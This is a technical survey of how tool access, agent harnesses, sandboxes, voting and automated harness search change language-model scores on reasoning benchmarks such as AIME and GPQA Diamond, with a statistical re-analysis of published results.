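Running out of tokens explains part of the gains for other models. Without tools, Opus 4.7 failed 128 problems because its response grew too long. With tools, it failed only four for that reason and solved 115 more problems overall. Lin and Xu's theorem describes this situation. The nominal limit was 16,384 output tokens, although some models averaged more, and a higher limit might have made Opus's gain much smaller. Anthropic's HLE tests allowed up to a million tokens, so they are much less likely to have this problem.

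The selection of problems may also have enlarged the gains. Pati and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one of the six frontier models failed it, which would have lowered the baseline scores if the models made those attempts without tools. On an easier set of 266 puzzles, tools added only 15 points to Sonnet's score and four to GPT-5.5's, but both models also had less room to improve. The share of errors that tools removed was nearly as large on the easier set as on the harder one, at 59% versus 64% for Sonnet and 33% versus 42% for GPT-5.5.

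The harness's stopping rule also had a large effect. When Pati and colleagues counted only the problems that Sonnet had solved within four rounds of tool calls, its score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%. This probably exaggerates the effect of a four-round limit, because the harness never told the models how many rounds they had, and a model that knew might have solved more problems within the limit.

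### Training models to use tools

Access to Python can lower a model's score even when the model hardly uses it. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking the tool on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The model made almost no calls, yet its score fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. The change to the prompt is the most likely cause, since the tool's output can't explain these losses.

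Cheng and colleagues then trained both models to use Python. They first fine-tuned the models on gpt-oss-120b's solutions to problems on which it did much better with tools than without. They also mixed in some solutions that used no tools. Next they applied reinforcement learning on 4,325 olympiad-level problems, rewarding correct final answers but not tool calls.

The paper reports average gains of 14.0 points for the 4B model and 14.8 for the 30B model on five mathematics competitions. These figures compare the trained models using tools to the original models without tools, so they include the effects of both training and tools. The trained models' scores without tools help separate the two effects.

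| Model and test | Original, no tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics average | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| 4B, GPQA Diamond | 64.4% | – | 68.8% |
| 30B, mathematics average | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.9% |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| 30B, GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | – | 75.4% |

Switching the tools on accounts for 10.5 points of the 4B model's 14.0-point gain and 9.1 points of the 30B model's 14.8-point gain. The paper's averages are not plain means of the five scores. With plain means, the total gains would be slightly larger, and the tools would account for somewhat more of them.

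On GPQA Diamond the models gained only 4.4 and 4.2 points. The paper gives no GPQA score for the trained models without tools, so the tools' share of these gains is unknown. The tools could have added almost nothing, since training alone added 3.5 and 5.7 points in mathematics.

Another experiment suggests that tools account for a small share of the gain from training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, trained two Qwen3 models on the same 2,795 mathematics problems, once with text-only reinforcement learning and once with their own method, which uses Python. On AIME 2024, text-only training raised the 4B model's score from 52.2% to 69.2%, and training with tools raised it to 73.5%. Comparing the tool-trained model only with the original would have shown a gain of 21 points, but text-only training could account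 for 17 of them.

Across both models and two years of AIME, the versions with tools beat the text-only versions by 1.5 to 4.3 points. On GPQA Diamond the margins were 1.1 and 0.6 points, small enough to be due to chance, even though the models ran code about four times per question. Some of the AIME margin may come from differences between the two training methods rather than from Python.

Training can also distort the no-tools baseline, as it may have done for o3. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model only on solutions that used tools, its BeyondAIME score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs it couldn't run and inventing their output. In one transcript it repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times until it hit the token limit.

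With tools, this version scored 53.5%. Switching its tools on and off would show a gain of 19.4 points, even though the original model scored slightly higher without tools than this version did with them. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought the score without tools back up to 49.0%. A large gap between a model's scores with and without tools can therefore partly reflect dependence on tools, and detecting this requires the original model's score.

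### Losses on problems a model can already solve

The largest reported losses from tools come from Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They let six models that they class as frontier use Python on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The models' scores fell by an average of 24.03 points on "simple" problems and rose by 12.76 on "complex" ones. They attribute the losses to models calling tools they don't need, which adds text that interferes with the models' reasoning.

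The definition of "simple" makes these figures misleading. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools, and the same eight attempts apparently also supplied the baseline score. The model will have been lucky on some of these problems, so its score on them will tend to fall when it tries them again, with or without tools.

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem, and tools make no difference. If it tries each problem eight times, it will by luck solve some of them at least four times, and its average on these "simple" problems will be 61%. On a new set of attempts at those same problems, it will average 50%, an apparent loss of 11 points. On the remaining "complex" problems, its average will appear to rise from 31% to 50%.

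To remove this bias, the table combines the simple and complex problems, weighting the published scores by the number of problems in each group.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 48% | −44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 57% | −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 26% | −3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 37% | −2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 31% | 30% | −1 |

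Four of the six models lose three points or less. Gemini 3 Pro may lose nothing, because its published percentages fit a total of 19 simple problems better than the 28 listed. The average loss across all six is about 11 points, or four without GPT-5.2.

Selection can't explain GPT-5.2's lower score with tools. On its 50 simple problems, it was right in 399 of 400 attempts without tools and in only 209 with them, so almost none of its success without tools could have been luck. Overuse of tools also seems unlikely, as the model made just 1.33 calls per problem. A fault in the tool set-up, such as answers being cut short, seems more plausible. Gemini 3 Pro also scored only about 60% without tools in the study, far below the 95.0% Google reported on AIME 2025.

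Overuse of tools doesn't fit the results for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 either. On their simple problems, DeepSeek-R1 lost 24 points while calling a tool about once every eight problems, and GLM-4.6 lost 16 points while calling one about once every fourteen. As with the Qwen models on BeyondAIME, the change of prompt may have caused some of the loss, and selection probably caused some too.

Zeng and colleagues found better evidence of overuse in a second experiment, which measured how often a model solved each problem over 1,024 attempts without tools. With that many attempts, luck hardly affects how a problem is classified. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time without them, and tended to hurt it on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time. Even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, it made an average of 2.2 tool calls.

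Many tool calls are unnecessary. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7B model with a small penalty for each call, its calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell by only about one point. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, likewise found that models often use tools to confirm an answer they have already worked out. Runs that used more compute were also less often correct, but harder problems could account for both.

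In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), tools slightly improved or lowered scores on mathematical tasks, but they sometimes reduced the number of tokens because a short program replaced a long written calculation. A user who pays by the token might prefer the version with tools even at the same score.

Tools can also make a model's reasoning worse while raising its score. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found that a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but solutions became less coherent as models called it more often. Errors shifted from arithmetic to faulty logic and unjustified assumptions. AIME scores only the final answer, so a gain there may overstate the benefit to someone who needs a valid argument.

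## Experiments that put one model in several harnesses on reasoning tests

Besides an interpreter, a harness includes a long system prompt, a control loop, stopping rules and sometimes memory. Switching only the interpreter on and off can't measure the whole harness's effect on scores, so researchers run one model alone and in several harnesses on the same questions. In the most detailed of these experiments, general-purpose harnesses often lowered scores. In others, a minimal sandbox or a harness designed for the task raised frontier models' scores by about ten points.

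### AlphaDiana's comparison

Zhou and colleagues built AlphaDiana to compare how one model performs on reasoning tests in different harnesses, and published their results in October 2026. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Reasoning Is More Than the Model*, they built it because existing evaluations either test models without a harness or compare several models in one harness, and neither shows how much the harness matters.

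The study tested three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6, alone and in OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. OpenCode is a coding agent, and the other two are general-purpose assistants. The answer-based tests were AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond, IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems with short answers), HLE-Verifiable (a selection of HLE questions) and MMMU-Pro (questions about images from many subjects). Each setup had four attempts at each AIME problem and one at each question in the other tests.

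All three harnesses lowered Qwen's score on all five tests. ZeroClaw raised Gemma's score on all five. Kimi's results were mixed. OpenClaw raised its score on HLE-Verifiable but lowered it on GPQA Diamond. None of the three harnesses beat the reference harness on either of the two interactive tests.

The direction of a change is weak evidence by itself. If harnesses made no difference, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a given pairing of model and harness would move the same way on all five tests one time in 16. With nine pairings, the chance that at least one would do so is about 44%. Gemma's five gains could therefore be luck, unless some of them were large. Qwen's scores moved the same way on all five tests with each of three harnesses, which is harder to attribute to chance. But those three comparisons share a baseline, so a lucky run by Qwen without a harness on one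 test would make all three harnesses look worse on that test.

### Questions gained and lost on GPQA Diamond

Zhou and colleagues also counted the GPQA Diamond questions that Qwen solved only in the harness ("gained") and those it solved only on its own ("lost").

| Qwen3.5-27B | Correct out of 198 | Score | Gained | Lost | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 159 | 80.3% | – | – | – | – |
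| In OpenClaw | 131 | 66.2% | 8 | 36 | −28 | 0.00003 |
| In OpenCode | 145 | 73.2% | 10 | 24 | −14 | 0.024 |
| In ZeroClaw | 154 | 77.8% | 13 | 18 | −5 | 0.47 |

The p-values come from applying McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, to the published counts. The test ignores every question with the same outcome in both conditions, because such a question favours neither. It then asks whether the remaining questions split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the harness makes no difference, each changed question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

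p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

For OpenClaw, the equivalent is 44 coin tosses with eight or fewer on one side, which happens about once in 39,000 tries, so OpenClaw almost certainly made Qwen worse at this test. For OpenCode, it is 34 tosses split 10 to 24 or more unevenly, which happens about 2.4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of harm, but a cautious reader would discount it a little because three harnesses were compared. A simple correction for three comparisons lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.7%, which OpenCode's result does not meet.

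ZeroClaw's split of 13 to 18 could easily have arisen by chance. The 95% range for its effect runs from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about three, so the data are consistent with a small benefit, no effect or a fairly serious loss. The range would be wider if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, because the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points instead of 2.8.

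Zhou and colleagues count crashes and timeouts as failures, so not all of the lost questions are cases of bad reasoning. Each attempt had a limit of about two and a half hours. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and test, a shorter limit would have kept at least 99% of the correct answers. The exception was Qwen in OpenCode on GPQA Diamond. Qwen was still producing correct answers near the limit there, so OpenCode might have lost fewer than 24 questions with more time.

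Marking is an unlikely cause, because no GPQA score changed when Zhou and colleagues marked the saved answers again under a stricter rule that accepted only boxed or clearly labelled answers. The largest change on any test was a four-point drop for Qwen in OpenCode on IMO-AnswerBench, so the original, more lenient rule had favoured the harness there.

### A second run of the model alone

The 8 to 13 questions that Qwen solved with a harness but missed alone are not enough evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that harnesses can add new solutions even while lowering overall accuracy. Qwen had one attempt per question in each condition, and a second run of Qwen alone would also solve some questions that the first run missed.

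Suppose the model solves a question with probability q on any attempt. It fails the first attempt and solves the second with probability q(1 − q), and it solves the first and fails the second with the same probability. Running the model alone twice therefore produces both gains and losses, in equal numbers on average, which is why McNemar's test remains valid with single attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how many answers might change through repetition alone. A model that always solves 140 of the 198 questions, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 38 half the time would average 159 correct answers, like Qwen. On a second run, it would on average solve 9.5 questions it had missed the first time and miss 9.5 it had solved. OpenClaw's eight gains and OpenCode's ten would then be about what repetition alone produces, and only their losses would be unusual.

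The same problem affects the number of questions that at least one of the four systems (Qwen alone and in each harness) solved. That number was 175, 16 more than Qwen solved alone. It doesn't show that the harnesses complement each other, because four runs of the invented model, with no harness, would solve about 176 questions at least once.

Qwen may be much more consistent than the invented model. If it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, most of the 16 extra solutions came from the harnesses. Running Qwen alone four times on the same questions would show how consistent it is, and would take no more attempts than the comparison used.

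### Removing tools, adding skills and keeping memory

In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues changed one component of a harness at a time. They removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from ZeroClaw and OpenCode, then tested both harnesses with Qwen and Kimi on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell for ZeroClaw in three of the four combinations of model and test, but rose for OpenCode in three of the four. The removal both took away the tools and shortened the prompt, so either could have caused the changes in accuracy.

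One of these gains was Kimi's in OpenCode on AIME 2026, where removing the tools added 12 correct attempts but reduced the number of problems solved at least once by one. Without tools, Kimi solved 29 problems on all four attempts and never solved the other one. With tools, it failed 16 attempts but never failed the same problem four times. Removing the tools must therefore have improved the results on at least five problems, and it worsened them on one. If it improved only five, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. If the 16 failures were spread over a dozen problems, the evidence that removing the tools helped would be far stronger.

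The second component was a library of "skills", files of written procedures that the model can open during a task. One library contained a seven-step method for quantitative problems, with reference material for the main areas of mathematics. The other contained 17 general skills, such as document handling and web development. Loading a library raised average accuracy in only two of 16 comparisons, both with Qwen.

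Web development advice unsurprisingly didn't help with chemistry, but the mathematics library generally did no better on AIME or GPQA. The models didn't simply ignore it. Kimi in ZeroClaw, for example, opened the mathematics library's main file on every GPQA attempt, and its accuracy still fell. Only two of the 16 comparisons showed gains, which is fewer than chance would usually produce if skills had no effect. However, each default run was the baseline for two comparisons, so one unusually good default run would make both libraries look worse.

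Zhou and colleagues tested memory by running Qwen on AIME 2026 in OpenCode, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw, with three memory settings for each. The harness either kept notes across four attempts at the same problem, kept them across all the problems in a run, or used notes from AIME 2025 that stayed fixed during the new test. In all three settings, OpenCode scored higher than it did with its defaults, while OpenClaw and ZeroClaw scored lower. All nine scores were below the 89.2% (107 of 120 attempts) that Qwen achieved without a harness.

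OpenCode put earlier solutions into the prompt, while OpenClaw and ZeroClaw searched for summaries. The format of the notes could explain the different effects, but the harnesses also differ in prompt length and control loop. When four attempts at one problem shared a memory, accuracy levelled off or fell in later attempts, perhaps because the model relied on its earlier wrong answers.

### Failures and costs

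Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, label the errors in 2,857 incorrect attempts. An attempt could have several labels. The most common were a reasoning error (83%), repetition without progress (67%) and a faulty check of an answer (58%). The sample includes attempts by models without a harness, so these percentages don't measure the faults of harnesses. They also don't show that repetition causes failure, because nobody labelled the correct attempts in the same way.

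The labels are only moderately reliable. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with two human annotators on 88% of the yes-or-no judgements, and the annotators agreed with each other on 87%. But most labels don't apply to most attempts, so annotators would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement between the model and the humans was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Some differences between harnesses are too large to be due to such errors. On HLE-Verifiable, 13% of the incorrect attempts in OpenCode ran out of tokens, time or steps, compared with none in ZeroClaw. Repetition was clearly less common in OpenCode for each model separately (19% versus 33% for Gemma, for instance). The overall rates were close, at 37% in OpenCode and 39% in ZeroClaw, because Qwen repeated itself most and made up a larger share of OpenCode's sample.

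On GPQA Diamond, Qwen's wrong answers in OpenClaw used on average 11.9 times as many output tokens as its right ones, compared with 2.2 times when it worked alone. The token records for the harnesses are incomplete, but so large a ratio suggests that some attempts ran for a very long time without making progress, which may explain many of the questions that OpenClaw lost. A better stopping rule could save many of those tokens, though it would recover few of the lost answers.

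A harness can also look cheap when it isn't. The cost of a correct answer is

tokens per correct answer = tokens per attempt / accuracy.

On 587 HLE-Verifiable questions, Gemma answered 164 correctly alone and 140 in OpenCode. In OpenCode it used 0.6% fewer output tokens per attempt than alone, but 16.5% more per correct answer. In OpenClaw, it used 63.9% more output tokens per correct answer than alone. The longest tenth of the attempts used 62.2% of all output tokens and produced no correct answers. These figures leave out input tokens, which add up as a harness repeatedly sends the growing conversation back to the model.

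The models didn't always do more work in a harness, however. On AIME 2026, Qwen wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens in OpenCode than it did alone. Across nearly 7,000 matched attempts per system, the median attempt took 429 seconds for the models alone and between 217 and 265 seconds in the harnesses. Serving conditions varied, so the times are only a rough guide to how much work the models did.

Each request had the same limit of 131,072 tokens, but the models could use different total amounts of reasoning. A model working in short steps may call a tool or give an answer sooner than it would when writing one long response. Some of the loss that seems to come from tools and prompts may therefore come from less reasoning. An experiment that required equal amounts of reasoning in both conditions could separate these causes.

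### Gains from a minimal sandbox

A much simpler harness had the opposite effect on AIME. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a virtual computer with three tools, for running commands, editing files and finishing the task. The system prompt encouraged the models to compute answers with programs and to explore freely. Each model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2025 sixteen times, both with and without the virtual computer.

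| Model | Alone | In the sandbox | Change in points | Tokens per problem, alone | Tokens per problem, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 97.9% | +10.1 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6% | 92.2% | +6.6 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8% | 97.7% | +7.9 | 14,900 | 16,800 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 90.2% | 94.4% | +4.2 | 25,700 | 14,900 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3% | 76.3% | +5.0 | 22,400 | 20,900 |
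| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0% | 41.5% | +15.5 | 2,500 | 10,400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0% | 32.5% | −13.5 | – | – |

The gains for GPT-5 and Claude on these problems are real, because with 480 attempts in each condition, luck on individual attempts contributes a standard error of at most two points. The gains are similar in size to those developers have published for AIME with a Python interpreter, so the interpreter may account for most of what the sandbox added.

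The token counts, which include the prompt and tool output, are evidence against extra computation as the explanation for some models' gains. Kimi gained 4.2 points while using 42% fewer tokens, and MiniMax gained five points while using slightly fewer. Qwen3-Coder gained the most but used four times as many tokens, so it might have improved almost as much by reasoning longer without tools.

The model could have found answers online, since the sandbox had internet access and solutions to AIME 2025 are easy to find. To guard against this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reworded the problems and read a sample of the transcripts by hand. These precautions are weaker than blocking sites and running automatic checks, as developers do for HLE.

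The results were less consistent on science questions, which are closer to those in GPQA Diamond. All seven models gained between 1.7 and 7.6 points on 650 undergraduate physics problems. On 450 chemistry questions, GPT-5 gained 0.5 points and Claude 1.1, both well within what chance could produce, although MiniMax gained 14.4. On 500 medical questions, GPT-5 lost 6.8 points and Kimi lost 5.0. A computer is less useful for diagnosis than for solving equations, and the models spent the fewest turns in the sandbox on the medical questions.

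Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did badly in the sandbox because it hardly used the computer. It took nearly twice as many turns as the other models, but fewer than 3% of its turns involved computation. It learned to avoid this drop in score through reinforcement learning in the sandbox on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Its sandbox score on AIME rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.0% that the trained model scored without the sandbox.

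### Harnesses designed for the task

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest contrast between general and specialised harnesses. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models on 22 sets of questions about images. GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.8% alone and 43.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, where it scored lower on 17 sets and higher on four. In a harness built for visual questions, it averaged 56.5% and improved on all 22.

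GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, scored 60.3% alone and 70.2% in the purpose-built harness, and it too improved on every test. This is good evidence that a harness can still help a very recent model on tests where only the answers are graded. Each figure comes from a single run, but all 22 scores are unlikely to have risen by chance.

The gains varied with what each test required. Astra gained 25.7 points on MMSearch-Plus, which involves looking up information about images, and 25.5 on a test of finding objects in pictures, but only about two on one of the spatial-reasoning tests. The harness includes web search and separate trained models that locate objects, read text and estimate depth. Much of the gain therefore comes from other systems' abilities rather than from a better way of organising Astra's own reasoning.

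Raising Luna's reasoning effort did not match the gain from the purpose-built harness. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues raised it from the second-highest setting to the highest, Luna's token spending multiplied by 2.7 and its average score rose by 0.7 points. Luna at medium effort in the harness beat Luna alone at maximum effort by about eight points, for at most 37% of the token cost. That cost doesn't include the computation used by the other trained models.

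The choice of harness made an even larger difference on questions about applying rules. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tax cases to work out. Models working alone had the whole tax statute in the prompt, while those in a harness could search it as a file. Terminus-2 lets a model type commands in a terminal, and Terminus-KIRA adds measures against stopping too early or accepting a wrong result.

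| Model | Alone | Codex CLI | Terminus-2 | Terminus-KIRA | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 34.3% | 51.4% | 60.0% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | – | 28.6% | 77.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 22.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | – | 22.9% | 11.4% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 22.9% | – |

The results in Dou and colleagues' table only partly fit their conclusion that harnesses help frontier models and hurt weaker ones. Qwen3.5-397B lost 24 points in Terminus-2 and gained 24 in Terminus-KIRA, so testing only one of these harnesses would have been misleading about the other. Kimi K2, the weakest of these models without a harness, improved in all three.

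The scores are also imprecise. Most of the harness results appear to come from only 35 cases, which would give a score near 50% a standard error of about 8.5 points. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its score without a harness and left more room for a harness to help. Each case had a ten-minute limit, and open-weight models in Terminus-KIRA timed out on a quarter of their trials, so slow servers may explain some of their losses. But timeouts can't explain all of them, because only 3% of the open-weight models' trials in Terminus-2 timed out, and Qwen3.5-122B did just as badly there.

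A simple harness can outscore a more elaborate one. *TxBench-PP* (2026) compared harnesses on questions about drug development, using the same models in each. Pi, a small harness with three tools, beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with Claude Opus models (95% range 1.2 to 7.8) and Codex by 5.5 points with GPT models (1.2 to 9.8). For comparison, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in Pi added 4.6 points. The study reports no scores for models without a harness, so it can't show whether using one helps.

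The largest gain is on questions that a model can hardly answer without sources. In *MuninAI* (2026), a harness for research groups raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on 199 questions from 38.7% to 87.4%. With outside web requests blocked, it scored 66.3%. A model of this size can therefore make good use of a harness when it lacks the information it needs, even though a Qwen model of about the same size did worse in every AlphaDiana harness.

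### Why AlphaDiana's losses may not apply more widely

AlphaDiana tested harnesses with their default settings, which suit work other than reasoning tests. ZeroClaw's tools cover scheduling, version control and the weather, among other things, and the model has to read their descriptions before it can start on a physics question. The sandbox had three tools and a prompt that encouraged calculation. This difference could explain why Kimi-K2-Thinking did better on AIME 2025 with the sandbox, while Kimi-K2.6 did better on AIME 2026 without OpenCode's tools. The comparison isn't clean, because the model and the problems also changed.

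The results also depend on which models were tested. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B are mid-sized, while developers train their largest models heavily on tool use. Kimi-K2.6 is much larger and still had mixed results, so size alone doesn't guarantee a gain. AlphaDiana includes no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini series. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did gain on AIME, but they are now more than a year old.

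The strongest current models already score too high on GPQA Diamond for a harness to add much. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, which leaves about eight questions wrong. In a single run, a harness's gain would be significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test only if it fixed at least six of those questions without getting any new ones wrong, or fixed all eight and got at most one new one wrong. Some of the eight may have wrong answer keys, and a harness couldn't fix those by reasoning correctly.

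## Voting, checking and automatically designed scaffolds

Some harnesses give a model no tools and only organise repeated calls to it. They may run the same question several times and take the most common answer, or have the model check and revise a draft. Any gain must come from using more computation or using it better, and comparing the harness with a single answer can't show how much each contributes.

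### Majority vote

A majority vote is the simplest harness of this kind. It runs the model on a question k times and submits the most common answer, breaking ties at random. Only that answer is scored, and a user could act on it, whereas Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is correct.

How much a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose the model is right with probability p on each attempt and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A vote among five attempts is then right with probability

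C(5, 3)p³(1 − p)² + C(5, 4)p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which is higher than p only if p is above one half. If every wrong answer is different, two correct attempts are enough to win, and a single correct attempt has a one-in-five chance in the tie.

| Chance of being right on one attempt | Vote of five, same mistake each time | Vote of five, every mistake different |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 34% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |
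| 60% | 68% | 93% |

Real mistakes fall somewhere between these extremes. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers and a GPQA question has four. Wrong answers will therefore match more often on GPQA, so a vote should help less there. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem every time, a vote can't help on either test.

### Comparing methods at equal computation

A majority vote over ten answers uses about ten times as much computation as one answer. If a researcher compares an elaborate harness that makes ten calls with a single answer, the measured gain includes whatever ten plain calls would have achieved. A fairer baseline is the simplest use of the same computation, such as a majority vote or one longer stretch of reasoning.

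Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested ways of using extra computation on AIME and GPQA Diamond. They ran seven open-weight models with a majority vote among eight attempts and with a beam search of width eight. A beam search builds an answer piece by piece, keeping the eight most probable partial answers at each step. For four of the models, the two methods' token counts differed by roughly 10% or less. The AIME scores below combine the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

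| Model | Tokens per question, beam search | Tokens per question, vote | AIME, beam search | AIME, vote | GPQA Diamond, beam search | GPQA Diamond, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 34,800 | 32,000 | 71.7% | 81.7% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 107,000 | 106,000 | 68.3% | 81.7% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98,900 | 89,600 | 78.3% | 85.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33,100 | 35,800 | 30.0% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 70.7% |

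The vote beat beam search on AIME for all seven models, by 7 to 35 points. On GPQA Diamond the two methods were never more than five points apart. How a harness uses its tokens can therefore matter a good deal on AIME but seems to matter much less on GPQA. The 35-point gap, for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, may be partly an artefact, because that model was limited to 5,000 tokens per answer and may have run out.

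The results table doesn't include scores for a single answer, so it shows which method used the tokens best but not how much the extra tokens helped. Agarwal and colleagues recommend one plain answer when the budget is small and the model reasons well at length. For a large budget, they recommend a majority vote among as many attempts as the budget allows, whatever the model.

Counting the tokens can also be tricky. Another method in the paper starts eight attempts at once and keeps the first to finish, because short attempts are often better. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 95% of its shorter attempts and 72% of its longer ones. With QwQ-32B this method scored 75% on AIME, and the paper lists about 10,400 tokens per question, a tenth of the number for the vote. But if the first attempt finished after about 9,600 tokens, the other seven had probably written about as much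 by then, for a total of about 77,000. A user who pays for every token would pay about a quarter less than for the vote.

### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, copies of a model answer a question separately and criticise one another's answers, and a final call produces the submitted answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared debate and four other multi-agent designs with the model alone. Each system had the same total limit on thinking tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which test whether a model can connect several facts, so the results may not carry over to AIME or GPQA.

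With 500 thinking tokens, the models averaged 39.0% alone, 38.0% in a debate and 37.6% in a chain of workers that each handled one step. With only 100 tokens, they averaged 37.0% in a debate and 29.0% alone, but that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. At every larger budget, the model alone was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

However, Tran and Kiela counted two systems as tied if their 95% ranges overlapped, which can happen even when a direct test would find a difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on FRAMES in a debate and 60.0% alone, both with a nominal budget of 500 tokens. Debate may have helped, but Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call tended to stop well short of the limit, so a system that makes several calls can get more reasoning out of the same nominal budget.

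Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect little from multi-agent designs. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents would pass to one another. The agents produce M from C, so M can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of C would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M. Real models are not perfect readers, and Tran and Kiela accept that dividing the work can help when a long or cluttered context confuses a single agent.

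The argument is even weaker in mathematics. The text of an AIME problem already determines its answer, so no information is missing. The difficulty lies in working the answer out, and the inequality does not measure that difficulty.

### Automated search for a better harness

Researchers have also used models to design harnesses. In ADAS, which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), one model writes a program that controls how a second model is called, for example to produce several drafts, then a criticism and a vote. ADAS scores the program on a set of validation questions, then shows the first model its earlier programs and prompts it to write a better one. Its designers wrote a special prompt for GPQA. ShinkaEvolve (2025) works on the same principle but is much more complex, with features including separate populations of programs and rules for choosing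 which ones to develop further.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares both systems with a much simpler search that samples 50 harnesses independently from a model and keeps the one with the best validation score. All three searches designed harnesses for GPT-4.1-nano, with up to ten calls per question. The validation set was AIME 2024, with three runs of each problem, and the final test was AIME 2025.

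The winning harness from each search scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. Majority votes over five and ten answers lost only about five points, and both beat all three designed harnesses on the 2025 problems. The winning harnesses' scores on the 2024 problems also fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran each harness ten times instead of three. In a single run, ShinkaEvolve's winner had a 49% chance of beating the random search's winner, so ShinkaEvolve's added complexity apparently brought no benefit.

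The 2025 problems may be harder, and GPT-4.1-nano may have seen some of the 2024 problems, because its training data runs to June 2024. Either could explain why voting lost five points, but not why the designed harnesses lost twice as much.

GPT-4.1-nano was a small model even when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and it is far behind current models. A stronger model might make better use of an elaborate harness, but it would also have much less room to improve on AIME. The experiment is better evidence of how a search can go wrong than of how much harness design could help a current model.

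### How a search selects lucky harnesses

A search that keeps the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each AIME problem needs roughly 60 runs to bring the standard deviation of the score down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with three runs it is about

0.5 × sqrt(60/3) = 2.2 points.

This figure covers only chance variation in individual attempts, which is the right error to use here because every harness in the search is tested on the same problems.

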